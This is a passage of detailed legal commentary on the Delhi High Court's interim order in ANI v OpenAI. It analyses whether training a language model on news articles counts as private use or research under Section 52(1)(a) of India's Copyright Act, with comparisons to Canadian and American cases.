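Ramanujan accepted that OpenAI's training process is private but objected that the *use* is not, because the process results in output for the public. The clause protects a dealing "for the purposes of" private use, so the disagreement is over whether a court should consider OpenAI's immediate purpose or its ultimate one. OpenAI's immediate purpose in storing an article is to train a model, which it does privately, but its ultimate purpose is to offer ChatGPT to the public.

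A test based on ultimate purpose would exclude many people whom the clause surely protects. A historian who copies newspaper articles at home to write a book also intends to produce something for the public. Justice Bansal similarly observed at paragraph 214 that research is normally "a closed activity" and that only its output reaches the public. His examples were an academic writing a book, a judge writing a judgment and a chemist developing a drug. This is a convincing reply to Ramanujan, provided the output does not contain the copied work.

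Verma also objects that OpenAI cannot describe the same training as both private use, which keeps things restricted, and research, which people do in order to share the results. But the historian's notes are private even though the book is not, and Parliament wrote "private use, including research", a clause that would contradict itself if the two were incompatible.

Verma's best-known comparison is with a restaurant, where nobody would call dinner for 10,000 customers a "private dinner". The comparison assumes that ChatGPT's customers receive what OpenAI copied, as diners receive their food. Justice Bansal found provisionally that they do not, because the responses ANI produced were not substantial reproductions of its articles. On that finding, the stored articles are more like cookbooks that a chef may study for commercial purposes but never shows to customers.

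The argument that OpenAI's use is private would be weaker if ANI proved at trial that the models memorise its articles. The public cannot open OpenAI's stored files, but anyone can query a model trained on them, and a model that had memorised an article could reproduce the text. Strictly, the memorised text would be a second copy, distinct from the stored one, and ANI could sue over the output separately. But a court would find it harder to describe the process as purely internal if the model reproduced the articles for users. Justice Bansal left memorisation for trial, so his view that the use is private depends partly on a fact that the parties still dispute.

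Verma also complains that companies can now copy whatever they want as long as they do not share it. He overlooks the fairness test, which a private use must still pass, but he has identified a weakness in using secrecy to decide what is private. Suppose a bank buys one subscription to a financial newsletter and copies every issue for its 5,000 employees. The copies stay within a closed group, so the bank's use appears to be private under the reasoning in paragraph 211, although the publisher has lost thousands of possible subscriptions. If only individuals could claim private use, the bank would fail the purpose test, but under Justice Bansal's reading only the fairness test could prevent the copying.

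ANI has asked the Division Bench to reject this reading. It argues that Justice Bansal broadened the exception for private use and research until it allowed commercial exploitation, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC declines to immediately restrain OpenAI from scraping ANI content*. Mishra reported that the judges listed the appeal for 5 December 2026. They could correct the account of *Malini Mallya* and drop the redundancy argument without ruling against OpenAI, since the ordinary meaning of "private" and the closed storage would still support OpenAI's case. To exclude companies altogether, they would need a reason to limit "private" to individuals, and neither the wording of the clause nor the notes to the two bills clearly gives one.

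## Is training a language model "research"?

Justice Bansal held at paragraphs 212 to 219 that OpenAI's training is research as well as private use. The research finding would matter most if an appeal court limited "private" to individuals. OpenAI could then pass the purpose test only if training is research and "including" extends the clause to research that is neither private nor personal. The Indian Music Industry argued that "including" limits the clause.

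On research, ANI argued briefly that OpenAI copies ANI's creative expression and generates responses without adding any creative input. The Digital News Publishers Association argued that only an individual researcher or student could claim the exception. Scaria replied that the model's learning gives no outsider access to the text and mainly serves to promote research.

### The dictionaries and *Blackwood*

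The Copyright Act does not define "research", so Justice Bansal began with Merriam-Webster, which defines the verb as "to study or investigate carefully". He then took two older definitions from Justice Ayyangar's 1958 Madras High Court judgment in *Blackwood And Sons Ltd. And Ors. vs A.N. Parasuraman And Ors*. Funk and Wagnalls defined research as "diligent protracted investigation especially for the purpose of adding to human knowledge". The Shorter Oxford defined it as "investigation directed to the discovery of some fact by careful study of a subject" and, more loosely, as "inquiry into things".

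In that case the publisher Macmillan sued a Madras firm that sold students' guides to Thomas Hardy's *The Return of the Native* and to a collection of Tagore's stories. The guides retold the stories partly in the authors' own words. The firm argued that it had copied for private study, research and criticism, but lost on all three grounds. Ayyangar held that private study does not involve publication. He consulted dictionaries for the meaning of "research" and thought it obvious that chapter summaries did not qualify.

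Justice Bansal mistakenly wrote at paragraph 213 that the Madras court in *Blackwood* had been interpreting Section 52(1)(a). It was applying the Copyright Act of 1911, a British statute that still governed the dispute and protected fair dealing for "private study, research, criticism, review or newspaper summary". Ayyangar thought the commas seemed to make each purpose independent of the others, so he had no reason to ask whether research had to be private. The mistake does not affect the dictionary definitions, but because the 1911 Act was worded differently, *Blackwood* offers no guidance on research as a part of "private or personal use".

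The firm's defeat is only a weak argument against OpenAI. The firm sold books containing the copied passages, so the judge asked whether published summaries were research. OpenAI says its research happens earlier, with copies that no customer sees.

A bigger problem is that the definitions differ. Merriam-Webster's requires only careful study, which arguably covers software that analyzes how words go together in a large body of text. The narrower wording in *Blackwood* would require a court to ask what fact OpenAI was trying to discover, or what it was adding to human knowledge.

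### What OpenAI is investigating

At paragraph 215, Justice Bansal relied on the steps of training, in which OpenAI screens the stored works, converts them into machine-readable form and trains the model repeatedly to correct its errors. He concluded that this "can be considered" a form of research "for generating new knowledge and advancing artificial intelligence systems".

The claim that training produces new knowledge is different from the claim that it advances artificial intelligence. The new knowledge could be the patterns of language that the model picks up. These patterns are real, and many had never been written down, but the model stores them as a vast set of numbers that no one can read as findings. It is easier to see how training advances artificial intelligence. Suppose a developer trains several small models on different selections of news articles to see which selection gives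 the best predictions. This is an experiment, and engineers can state and use its result. The articles are research material in that experiment, much as blood samples are in a medical laboratory.

The developer then uses what it has learned to train the large model it will sell. At this point the copying looks more like manufacture. Justice Bansal's example of research at paragraph 214 was a chemist developing a drug, but the factory that makes the tablets is not doing research. OpenAI could reply that nobody can separate the two stages so neatly, because developers often find out what a large model can do only by training it. This is a good reply, but it depends on facts about how OpenAI works, and the judge had no witnesses on the subject at the interim stage. His finding covers every training run, whatever the developer hoped to learn from it.

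The reasoning in paragraph 215 may also cover much more than chatbots. A company that builds a spam filter or an ad-targeting system also screens text, converts it into numbers and repeatedly corrects the software's errors. If these steps are enough, almost all machine learning on text is research, and the word does little to limit the exception. A court could avoid this by asking what the developer was trying to find out about language or models. OpenAI could probably answer that question for much of its work, but paragraph 215 does not require it to.

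### Typewriters and robot teachers

Justice Bansal accepted that Parliament could not have imagined language models when it last amended the clause in 2012. To bring them under the clause, he used "updating construction", under which a court reads an old statute's words to cover later technology. He relied on a five-judge Supreme Court decision about typewriters for this approach.

S.J. Choudhary was on trial for murder and explosives offences. The prosecution wanted an expert to identify the machine on which someone had typed an important document. Section 45 of the Indian Evidence Act, 1872 allows expert opinion on foreign law, science, art, handwriting and, since 1899, finger impressions. It does not mention typewriting, and the first practical typewriter went on sale only in 1874. The trial court excluded the expert and the Delhi High Court agreed. Justice Verma (1996), in *State (Through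 CBI/New Delhi) vs S.J. Choudhary*, held that the evidence was admissible. (He is not the Verma who wrote about the OpenAI judgment.)

Justice Bansal says the Supreme Court relied on updating construction to give "science" a wider meaning, but that was only part of its reasoning. Justice Verma first consulted several dictionaries and found it "inevitable" that the study of typewriting came within the natural meaning of "science". He then quoted a textbook by Francis Bennion on updating construction and gave an additional reason, that "handwriting" in an 1872 statute must now include typewriting because typing had become the more common way to write. Courts had long read "telegraph" in Acts of 1863 and 1869 in the same way, to include the telephone.

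If the analysis of text by software is research in ordinary English, OpenAI hardly needs updating construction, since a general word can cover examples its drafters never thought of. If it is not, OpenAI must show that training serves the same purpose as the research Parliament had in mind, as the telephone served the same purpose as the telegraph. Justice Bansal used both dictionary definitions and updating construction, without saying whether the definitions alone would have been enough.

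Chaitanya Kumar Verma, the lawyer who criticised the judgment in Bar and Bench, argues that updating covers only new ways of doing the same thing, such as the move from handwriting to typing, and not "a completely different activity" with a different beneficiary. He says that research in copyright law means a person studying a text to learn something, and that even the precedents the court cited define it as study by a human being. He is wrong about *Blackwood*, where the definition refers to adding to "human knowledge" but does not specify who must do the investigating, a question the court had little reason to consider in 1958.

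Justice Bansal's best-known example does not answer the rest of the objection. Section 52(1)(i) allows a teacher to reproduce a work "in the course of instruction". At paragraph 218, he wrote that if a robot replaced the teacher, it would be "regressive" to say that only a human could use the exception, and he cited a newspaper report about a 17-year-old who had built a robot teacher. But the robot would be doing the teacher's job for the same pupils, so even Chaitanya Verma could accept the example. The example helps OpenAI only if training is already the kind of activity that the Act protects.

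Justice Bansal also did not need to say that research "is now being done through Artificial Intelligence". The defendant is OpenAI, not its model, so the question under the Act is what OpenAI did with ANI's articles. OpenAI's engineers could be the researchers and the training software their instrument, just as an astronomer who uses software to sort pictures of galaxies is still the one doing the research. This would be a modest update, similar to the one in *Choudhary*. Justice Bansal came close to this view when he wrote that the research is "at the behest of humans and for the benefit of humans". But that is also true of a company's payroll software, so for training to count as research, the engineers must also be investigating something.

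Bennion does not make a different beneficiary a separate test. In the passage Justice Verma quoted, Bennion says courts should give effect to "the true original intention" of a statute while allowing for changes in technology, social conditions and the meaning of words. Whom Parliament meant to benefit is evidence of that intention, but it is not strong evidence against OpenAI, because companies were doing research long before Parliament made research part of private use in 1994, and their owners and customers benefited from it.

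The claim that training is a different *activity* is more serious. Someone who copies an ANI article for research usually wants to know what it reports, or how the journalist reported it, while OpenAI has no particular interest in any one article. But linguists also build large collections of newspaper text to count how often words occur together, and may never read most of the articles. Few people would deny that this is research. It resembles training much more closely than the robot teacher does, and it suggests that Chaitanya Verma's definition, a person studying a text, is too narrow even for human researchers. The comparison does not settle the case in OpenAI's favour, because the linguist wants to learn about the language, while OpenAI may only want a model that works.

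Whether Parliament should have decided all this is a separate objection, which would remain even if the judge had applied the doctrine correctly.

### Private research with a public result

In Bar and Bench, Chaitanya Verma also objects that the same use cannot be both private and research. This objection depends on his claim that the purpose of research is to share the results with the public, which he attributes to the court's own definition. But none of the three dictionaries mentions sharing. The nearest phrase is "adding to human knowledge", and the word "especially" before it suggests that this is the usual purpose of research, not a requirement.

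Paragraph 214 removes any remaining contradiction, since the research can be closed even though its output is public. But it does not help show that training *is* research, so OpenAI still needs paragraph 215 for that. Many closed activities that come before a public output are not research, such as laying out a newspaper's pages before it goes on sale.

The judge's examples also involve different kinds of output. An academic publishes findings, and a judge writing a judgment sets out what he or she learned from the authorities. A chemist's work may lead only to a drug, with the company keeping much of the knowledge to itself. ChatGPT is more like the drug, because its users get answers but not the model's parameters or a record of what the engineers discovered. This does not disqualify OpenAI, because the clause does not require anyone to publish, and such a requirement would exclude much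 of the work of industrial laboratories.

Secrecy may still hurt OpenAI on the facts, because keeping more to itself strengthens its claim to private use but makes it harder to say that training adds to human knowledge. OpenAI would then have to rely on a broader meaning of research that includes investigating something for one's own purposes. Chaitanya Verma has therefore found a reason for the court to be clearer about which definition it was using, though not a contradiction.

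### What the Canadian cases decided about research

The best authority for a broad definition of research comes from Canada. Justice Bansal cited two Canadian decisions when considering commercial use, at paragraphs 180 and 181, but did not return to them when he asked whether training is research. He described Section 29 of the Canadian Copyright Act as *pari materia* with Section 52(1)(a), meaning the two provisions deal with the same subject and courts should read them alike.

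The Canadian and Indian provisions are least alike in how they treat research, which is where OpenAI most needs them to match. Canada's section 29 now protects fair dealing for "research, private study, education, parody or satire", but it covered only research and private study when the Canadian court decided the two cases. Research is a separate purpose in both versions, whereas India's clause has tied it to private use since 1994.

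The older decision is the law library case, *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that lawyers do research when they prepare to advise clients or argue cases. OpenAI also relied on the court's remark that research is not limited to private contexts, but that remark does not carry over because the Indian and Canadian provisions are worded differently. The holding about lawyers transfers more easily because it depends on the ordinary meaning of research, which would seem to include looking up cases for a paying client.

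The library also refused requests that did not appear to be for research or another permitted purpose, and a reference librarian reviewed doubtful cases and unusually large requests. The Supreme Court of Canada took these limits into account when it found that the copying was research-based and fair. Someone had asked for each text and had a reason to read it. A crawler collects articles for training without any such request, so *CCH* is at best a distant comparison on the facts.

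The Supreme Court of Canada defined research much more broadly in *Society of Composers, Authors and Music Publishers of Canada v. Bell Canada* (2012), usually called *SOCAN v. Bell*. Bell, Apple and other companies sold music downloads and let customers listen to free extracts, usually of 30 to 90 seconds, before buying. SOCAN, which collects royalties for composers and publishers, wanted payment for the extracts. It argued that research means systematic investigation "to establish facts and reach new conclusions", and that it must be done to make creative works.

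The court rejected both requirements. It held that research can be "piecemeal, informal, exploratory, or confirmatory", and that people can do it purely out of personal interest. A customer who plays an extract to check that it is the right song is doing research. The judges saw no reason to define research more narrowly, because the statute also protected private study, which need not involve creativity.

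If an Indian court adopted this definition, OpenAI would no longer have to show that training produces new knowledge, and ANI's complaint about the lack of creative input would also fail. Scaria cited *SOCAN v. Bell* to Justice Bansal in support of a broad reading, but the judge's own analysis mentions it only in a footnote about commercial use. He relied instead on *Blackwood* for the meaning of research. One of the definitions there requires "the discovery of some fact", which is close to what SOCAN proposed and the Canadian judges rejected. An Indian appeal court that wants to use both cases will have to choose between their definitions.

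It will also have to consider why the Canadian definition is so generous. The Supreme Court of Canada explained that the first step of the test sets a "relatively low threshold" because the hard analysis comes at the second step, fairness. There, Canadian judges look at six factors, including how much the defendant copied and whether it had an alternative. As Geist notes, Justice Bansal instead asked three questions of his own. If the Indian fairness test is less demanding, a very broad definition of research will allow copying that a Canadian court might stop.

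Another part of the Canadian reasoning does not fit Indian law. In *SOCAN v. Bell*, the judges considered the purpose of the customers who listened to the extracts, and treated the sellers' purpose as irrelevant at the first step. Similarly, in *CCH* they let the library rely on the lawyers' research. The Bombay High Court, by contrast, refused to let the streaming service Wynk rely on its listeners' private use, and Justice Bansal accepted that ruling. OpenAI can therefore defend its training as research only if it was doing research itself, not because students and scientists use ChatGPT for research.

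Justice Bansal treated training a language model as research, which goes beyond anything in the Canadian decisions. The lawyers in *CCH* wanted to read the texts, and the customers in *SOCAN v. Bell* listened to the music. Neither case concerned a company that copied works so that software could analyse them. As Geist points out, Canadian courts have not yet ruled on fair dealing and AI training, although Canadian news organisations have also sued OpenAI. *CCH* and *SOCAN v. Bell* give good support for reading "research" generously, but they do not decide whether training a language model is research.

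## Does a commercial purpose rule the exception out?

ANI's first objection under the purpose test was that the exception for "private or personal use, including research" does not cover anything done for profit. OpenAI sells premium ChatGPT subscriptions, a version for companies, and access for developers who build its models into their own products. ANI argued that OpenAI uses the articles to improve ChatGPT and so earn more from it. Justice Bansal assumed that the purpose was commercial, and held at paragraph 190 that this alone does not deprive OpenAI of the exception. Hindustan Times reported that ANI complains on appeal that he gave too little weight to OpenAI's alleged admission of commercial exploitation. That complaint does not answer his reasoning, which already assumes a commercial purpose. To answer it, ANI needs to show that the clause excludes commercial use.

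### The argument from silence

Justice Bansal's main reason, at paragraphs 176 to 179, was the way Parliament drafted the rest of Section 52(1). Five other clauses contain limits connected with profit, which the Delhi High Court set out in footnotes:

| Clause | What it permits | The limit |
|---|---|---|
| (ad) | copying or adapting a computer programme from a legally obtained copy | "non-commercial personal use" |
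| (k)(ii) | playing a recording in public as part of a club's activities | the club must not exist or operate for profit |
| (l) | performing a work as an amateur club or society | a non-paying audience, or the benefit of a religious institution |
| (n) | storing a work electronically to preserve it | a "non-commercial public library" that already has a non-digital copy |
| (o) | making up to three copies of a book that is not for sale in India | a "non-commercial public library" |

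Clause (a) does not expressly exclude commercial use. The judge concluded that Parliament knew the difference between commercial and non-commercial use, and excluded commercial use only where it said so. OpenAI, Scaria and the think tank IGAP had all made similar arguments.

The Indian Music Industry and the Digital News Publishers Association drew the opposite conclusion from clause (ad). They said that because Parliament had limited personal use to non-commercial use there, the court should read the same limit into clause (a). This argument is weak because it would make Parliament's choice of different words pointless. Clause (ad) also weakens their case in a way that Justice Bansal did not mention, since Parliament would not have needed to put "non-commercial" before "personal use" if "personal use" already excluded trade. The clause goes back to a 1999 bill, so Parliament already had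 a phrase for excluding commercial use when it added "personal" to clause (a) in 2012, but did not use it.

The other four clauses are weaker evidence because they mostly restrict who may act or who may listen, which shows little about how Parliament would have limited the purpose of a private use. Parliament may also have left commercial purpose unmentioned in clause (a) because it thought the word "private" was enough to keep businesses out. The Indian Music Industry argued similarly that "private use" excludes commercial use. Comparing clause (a) with the other clauses cannot fully answer that argument, which depends on what "private" means.

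Justice Bansal also relied on the two other purposes in clause (a). Sub-clause (ii) can protect a critic who is paid to write a book review. He cited Justice Shakdher's 2010 judgment in *Super Cassettes Industries Ltd. Vs Hamar Television Network Pvt. Ltd. & Anr* on reviews, as authority that commercial use does not in itself make a dealing unfair. Sub-clause (iii) protects the reporting of current events, and a journalist or news agency may charge for that reporting. ANI itself sells news, so it would be unlikely to want a rule that limits fair dealing to non-commercial use.

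These examples show that "fair dealing", the phrase that introduces all three purposes, cannot mean non-commercial dealing. They show less about sub-clause (i), the only one containing the words "private or personal". Ramanujan made the same point about another precedent. Reviewers and reporters normally work for publication, so their freedom to earn money does not show whether a private use can be commercial.

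The Canadian law library case, *CCH*, comes closer, because the court treated lawyers "carrying on the business of law for profit" as researchers. A lawyer who reads cases in the office before advising a client is doing research that is both private and paid. *CCH* gives a realistic example of the combination ANI says is impossible, even though the Canadian clause does not require research to be for private use.

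The Canadian judges said, however, that research for commercial purposes might be less fair than research for charitable ones, which made profit relevant to the second step of the test. Justice Bansal adopted their view of the first step, but none of his three fairness questions concerns whether the defendant is working for profit.

The Indian government has also assumed that fair dealing can cover some commercial uses. According to a law firm's article in Managing IP, a minister told Parliament that users of generative AI must obtain permission to use works commercially "if such use is not covered under the fair dealing exceptions". That condition would be unnecessary if no commercial use could qualify. But a minister's answer does not bind a court, and the minister did not say which commercial uses are covered.

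### The decisions ANI relied on

ANI told the court it was settled law that a commercial user cannot claim the exception for private use. Its closest precedent was *Rupendra Kashyap vs Jiwan Publishing House*, a Delhi ruling by Justice Lahoti (1996). The Central Board of Secondary Education had given Rupendra Kashyap the sole licence to publish its past Class X and XII examination papers in return for a quarter of the printed price. Two other publishers sold books containing the same papers, with answers they had written themselves, and argued that this was fair dealing for research and private study.

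Justice Lahoti rejected the defence and granted an interim injunction. He wrote that the exception is for "the person conducting research or private study", not for a publisher who infringes copyright by publishing a book "for commercial exploitation", even if readers may use the book for those purposes.

The passage explains that the publishers lost because the students were the ones studying. Justice Bansal correctly read the case this way at paragraph 187, although the phrase "commercial exploitation" supports ANI when taken alone. If the publishers had copied the papers only to work out their own answers, Justice Lahoti would have faced a different question.

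Another part of *Jiwan* is less helpful to OpenAI. The publishers had argued that students needed the papers and that a monopoly was against the public interest. Justice Lahoti replied that the Indian statute "does not provide for defense in the name of public interest". Justice Bansal made public interest one of his three fairness questions but did not discuss this passage there. The two judgments are compatible if public interest counts only after a defendant has shown a listed purpose. ANI could still cite *Jiwan* against any argument that ChatGPT's benefits make up for the lack of a listed purpose.

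The streaming case from Bombay contains broader language. Tips Industries owned the rights to more than 25,000 sound recordings, which the music service Wynk offered to its subscribers. Wynk's licence ended in 2016 and the companies could not agree on a new fee, but Wynk did not remove the songs. Subscribers could stream a song on demand or download it to play offline, and Wynk had also sold permanent copies. Its counsel argued that Wynk was merely enabling private or personal use, and compared a subscriber who keeps a song on the app to someone who records a programme at home to enjoy later.

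Justice Kathawalla (2019), in *Tips Industries Ltd vs Wynk Ltd. And Anr*, held that the exception was "not available to the Defendants at all". Wynk was selling and renting out recordings for its own commercial benefit, and he said its activities could "never be termed as 'private' or 'personal use' or 'research'". He therefore saw no need to consider whether the dealing was fair.

Justice Bansal is right that Wynk delivered the songs to third parties, but his distinction leaves out a sentence that helps ANI. Kathawalla also wrote that the defence may be available "in a given case, to an individual user". The Federation of Indian Publishers and Ramanujan both cited the judgment for the view that only individuals qualify, but the sentence probably does not go that far. Wynk was relying on what its subscribers did, so the natural contrast was between a subscriber, who might have a defence,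 and the service, which did not. The case did not involve a company that wanted songs for a purpose of its own. A Bombay judgment is also only persuasive in Delhi, not binding.

The ruling has more standing than most interim decisions. When Wynk appealed, Justice Patel (2022), in *Wynk Ltd & Anr v Tips Industries Ltd*, described it as "an authoritative pronouncement on a question of law", even though the suit had not gone to trial. But the argument on appeal centred on other issues, especially whether an online service could use the statutory licence for broadcasters, so his description adds little weight to the finding on private use.

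ANI's third authority, *Bhandari*, appears to state the rule ANI needs. In that case, which concerned guide books, a Division Bench of the Delhi High Court wrote that "commercial exploitation will take the matter outside the ambit of 'fair use'". Justice Bansal replied that the judges were discussing the clause on teaching. The paragraph as a whole does discuss that clause, but the sentence itself is broader, because the judges based it on "the law laid down in various cases".

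His other reply is more convincing. The defendants sold their guide books for profit and still won, and the judges accepted that such a book could be "fair use". So they cannot have meant that commercial exploitation always defeats the defence.

### Whose purpose counts?

*Jiwan* and the Wynk case establish that a business that supplies a work to its customers cannot defend its copying by pointing to how those customers use the work. Neither case decides whether a business may rely on its own private purpose. Justice Bansal held that it may if the use is in fact private, and he found that OpenAI's was. Intepat rightly warns against treating commercial purpose and private use as one question. Under the order, a company's use can be private even if the company profits from it, and a charity that gives copies to the public is not making private use of the work, even if the copies are free.

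Justice Bansal's use of *Rameshwari* complicates the rule against relying on someone else's purpose. At paragraph 185, he cited the photocopy shop in that case as another business that had won under Section 52, because the Division Bench had accepted that teachers and pupils cannot be expected to buy their own photocopiers. But the shop itself taught nobody. It won because of its customers' purpose, and the publishers in *Jiwan* could not rely on their customers' purpose in the same way.

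The likely explanation is that the shop was copying on the university's behalf. SpicyIP reported at the time that the course packs contained parts of books prescribed in the syllabus, and the Division Bench treated the photocopying as reproduction by a teacher in the course of instruction. The *Jiwan* publishers and Wynk, by contrast, chose what to offer and sold it to whoever would pay. A business may therefore be able to rely on a customer's purpose when it copies for that customer, as the library in *CCH* did when it copied cases that lawyers requested. OpenAI cannot make this argument, because no ChatGPT user asks it to copy ANI's articles for training.

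Chaitanya Kumar Verma, writing in Bar and Bench, thinks the order departs from the precedents. He argues that OpenAI, like the publishers and the music service, makes unauthorised copies for a large user base to earn money, and that only the technology has changed. But he sums up the two cases as holding that "commercial intermediaries cannot put forward the end users' research defence", and OpenAI claims to be the researcher itself rather than relying on its users' research.

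Justice Bansal provisionally found that ChatGPT does not substantially reproduce ANI's articles. On that finding, what the customers receive is also different. An encyclopaedia publisher whose editors copy newspaper articles to check facts also profits from a large public, the feature Verma emphasises, but few people would say that it supplies newspapers.

Verma's better argument is that Parliament had no need to write "non-commercial" in clause (a), because "private or personal use" already excludes a corporation that trades with the public. If he is right, the argument from silence fails. But clause (ad) weakens his reading of "personal", since Parliament thought it necessary to add "non-commercial" there. His restaurant comparison does not support his reading of "private", because a dinner open to anyone is public whether or not the guests pay, and a family's dinner at home is private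 even if they pay a caterer to cook it.

In its appeal, ANI makes a slightly different argument, that the clause does not permit commercial exploitation "at scale", according to Mishra. Scale does not help with the purpose test, because a company that copies one article for profit has the same kind of purpose as a company that copies a million. The amount of copying is better considered under fairness, which is a matter of degree.

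### Three kinds of stored copy

Justice Bansal's distinction requires a court to look beyond the act of storage and ask whether the work itself will reach customers. Otherwise, a streaming service could call its storage of songs private for the same reason OpenAI does, since outsiders cannot hear the songs on its servers until a subscriber presses play. That claim fails because the service stores the songs in order to send them out.

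The same service might also use software to learn which songs sound alike, so that it can make better recommendations. No subscriber would receive a song through that analysis. The analysis could qualify as private research under the reasoning in paragraphs 189 and 215, even though the company hopes to profit from it. A single stored file could then serve both a purpose the clause protects and one outside it. The service could not use the research to excuse the streaming, and a court would need evidence of why the service had kept the file.

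A law firm that stores journal articles for its lawyers to consult is an easier case. Clients pay for advice and do not receive the articles. The firm uses them for its own purpose, which *CCH* supports calling research. If ANI were right, the firm would be outside the exception because it charges for its work. Ramanujan's reading would exclude even a lawyer who practises alone, while allowing a student to copy the same article, since he argued that the clause protects individuals and not "a defendant with a commercial motive". Parliament could have drawn the line there, but "research" would then exclude much of the research that people do for a living. But if the firm sent the articles to clients as a paid service, it would be in much the same position as the publishers in *Jiwan*.

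A model developer's training set resembles the law firm's collection more than the streaming service's, because customers pay for something the developer makes after analysing the texts. The developer copies far more than a law firm does, and it sells its product to millions of people rather than advising one client. Those differences may make the copying less fair, but they do not turn the developer's purpose into its customers' purpose. The comparison with the law firm would fail if the model reproduced the articles it was trained on, because the developer would then be delivering the works themselves, as Wynk did.

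The distinction is harder on vendors that collect text and sell it to developers. A vendor's customers may well be doing research, but the vendor supplies them with the articles, just as the *Jiwan* publishers supplied students with examination papers. The vendor might try to rely on *Rameshwari* by showing that a developer had told it exactly what to copy. Otherwise it would fail the purpose test, while a developer that ran its own crawler could pass, even if both earned the same amount from the articles.

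### The comparison with American fair use

Critics have often described Indian fair dealing as narrower than American fair use, so SpicyIP finds it ironic that the order is more liberal about commercial use. American courts consider commercial use under the first of their four fair-use factors. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the US Supreme Court said that it matters less the more transformative a new work is, meaning the more its purpose or character differs from the original's. American courts still weigh it, whereas Justice Bansal gave it no separate weight.

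SpicyIP welcomes this as a stronger research exception that reduces uncertainty for innovators, and says it makes commerciality effectively irrelevant to fair dealing. The claim about commerciality is correct for the purpose test but a little too strong for the fairness test, where Justice Bansal asked whether OpenAI's use competes with ANI. A business is more likely to compete with ANI than a student is.

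For AI training, the practical difference from America may be small. Contreras (2026) reports that, by July 2026, the commercial developers Anthropic and Meta had won on training in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, although the judge in *Kadrey* thought that training would usually not be fair use. A third developer, Ross, had lost and was awaiting a decision on its appeal. A commercial purpose had not prevented a developer from winning when the court considered the training transformative enough.

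The difference would matter more to a company that copies articles only for its employees to read. That use is hardly transformative, so in America the company would have little to offset its commercial motive. In India, the motive would not count against the company under the purpose test.

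## Must the copy come from a lawful source?

ANI's second objection under the purpose test was that fair dealing protects electronic storage only if the stored copy is not an infringing one, and that OpenAI's copies infringe because OpenAI made them without permission. The Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry supported this argument. Justice Bansal rejected it at paragraphs 191 to 201, holding that the Act sets no such condition for ordinary works and that, in any event, OpenAI had copied articles that ANI published for free on its own website.

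### The grammar of the Explanation

The objection relies on the Explanation that Parliament added to Section 52(1)(a) in 2012. The Explanation provides that the "storing of any work in any electronic medium" for the purposes in the clause "shall not constitute infringement of copyright". A phrase between commas, beginning with "including", extends this to incidental storage of "any computer programme which is not itself an infringing copy".

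The dispute is over whether "which is not itself an infringing copy" describes "computer programme" or "any work". If it describes "computer programme", someone who stores a news article does not have to show that the copy is lawful. If it describes "any work", the condition applies to OpenAI.

OpenAI relied on the commas, because the sentence is still complete without the phrase between them and then protects the storing of any work unconditionally. The disputed words also directly follow "computer programme", the noun a reader would naturally connect them with. Justice Bansal agreed at paragraph 194 and took the phrase to cover a programme that someone stores incidentally while storing a work, as Scaria had also suggested.

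ANI replied that the whole Explanation is about "any work", so the condition must apply to any work too. It also argued that the word "itself" separates the lawfulness of the storing from the lawfulness of the copy. But "itself" fits equally well if the condition covers only computer programmes. If a person saves an article together with a pirated programme for opening it, "itself" makes clear that the programme has to be legitimate in its own right.

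The Indian Music Industry called "including" the "crucial connecting link" between the two parts of the sentence, and argued that commas do not control its meaning. But "including" normally introduces an example, and a limit on the example does not automatically apply to everything else. Suppose a lease allows "any pet, including any dog which is not itself dangerous". Grammatically, only dogs have to be safe. A tenant with a venomous snake might still lose, because it is hard to see why a landlord would worry only about dogs. The music industry's argument would be similarly strong if Parliament had no reason to single out computer programmes.

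Parliament had a reason to exclude pirated programmes from the Explanation. Clauses (aa), (ab) and (ad) of Section 52(1) permit certain uses of computer programmes, but only by people who obtained their copy lawfully. Letting people store pirated programmes whenever they were also saving something else would have undermined those clauses.

ANI also pointed out that the main clause excludes computer programmes, and argued that an Explanation cannot enlarge the provision it explains. Justice Bansal answered at paragraph 195 that the phrase does not enlarge the provision and only clarifies that storing a pirated programme is unprotected, even if the storage is incidental. That is not quite right, because the phrase also protects the incidental storage of a legitimate programme, which the main clause does not. But the phrase has that effect on ANI's reading too, so the argument gives no reason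 to prefer ANI's reading.

The drafting history does not settle the matter. The notes to the 2010 bill, republished by the media-law website IPRMENTLAW (2018), describe the Explanation as meant to "clarify" the position, but only repeat its wording. Parliament made small changes to neighbouring clauses between the bill and the 2012 Act but left the Explanation as it was, and the commas are in the same places in the text of the Act published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property.

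### Conditions in the neighbouring clauses

Justice Bansal's best evidence is that Parliament wrote a condition about infringing copies into clause (c) but not into clause (a). Clause (c) protects temporary storage for providing electronic links, unless the person responsible knows, or has reasonable grounds for believing, that the stored copy infringes. He slightly misstated this condition at paragraph 196, writing that the person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the copy does *not* infringe, but the mistake does not affect his argument.

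This argument from silence is stronger than the one he used on commercial purpose. Parliament enacted clause (c) and the Explanation in the same section of the 2012 Act. Both concern electronic storage, and clause (c) covers works of every kind. That section also rewrote clause (n), under which a public library may store a work electronically only if it already has a non-digital copy. Since Parliament was setting conditions of this kind for ordinary works, it could easily have written one into clause (a).

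### The photocopier and the scanner

Justice Bansal also thought ANI's reading would have absurd results. At paragraph 197, he gave the example of a researcher who photocopies a page from a book in a public library and can claim fair dealing. On ANI's reading, the same researcher would lose the defence by scanning the page and storing it on a device. OpenAI had similarly argued that ANI's reading would let people copy an online article by hand or on a typewriter but never save it electronically.

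This is a good answer to ANI, which argued that OpenAI's new copy infringes because OpenAI had no licence to make it. But people with a licence do not need an exception, so on ANI's view the Explanation would protect almost nobody. ANI's argument is also circular, because under Section 2(m) a copy that Section 52 protects is not an infringing copy.

The example is less effective against the Digital News Publishers Association, which argued that OpenAI must also have accessed the articles lawfully. The researcher meets that condition because the library's book is a lawful copy, so scanning the page would be as safe as photocopying it. Under the association's argument, the law would treat scanning and photocopying differently only if the book were pirated, since the Explanation covers only electronic storage. Parliament might have had a reason for that difference, because digital copies spread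 more easily. The example therefore does not rule out a condition about the source of a copy, and the court has to rely on the commas and clause (c) to reject one.

### The free website and *Bartz*

Even a lawful-source requirement would not have helped ANI much on these facts. The Delhi High Court noted at paragraph 200 that ANI had not accused OpenAI of using unauthorised sources or breaking through a paywall. The parties did not dispute that OpenAI obtained its copies from material freely available on ANI's website. Justice Bansal concluded that "in any event" OpenAI had not obtained an infringing copy. An appeal court could therefore disagree with his reading of the commas and still reject the objection.

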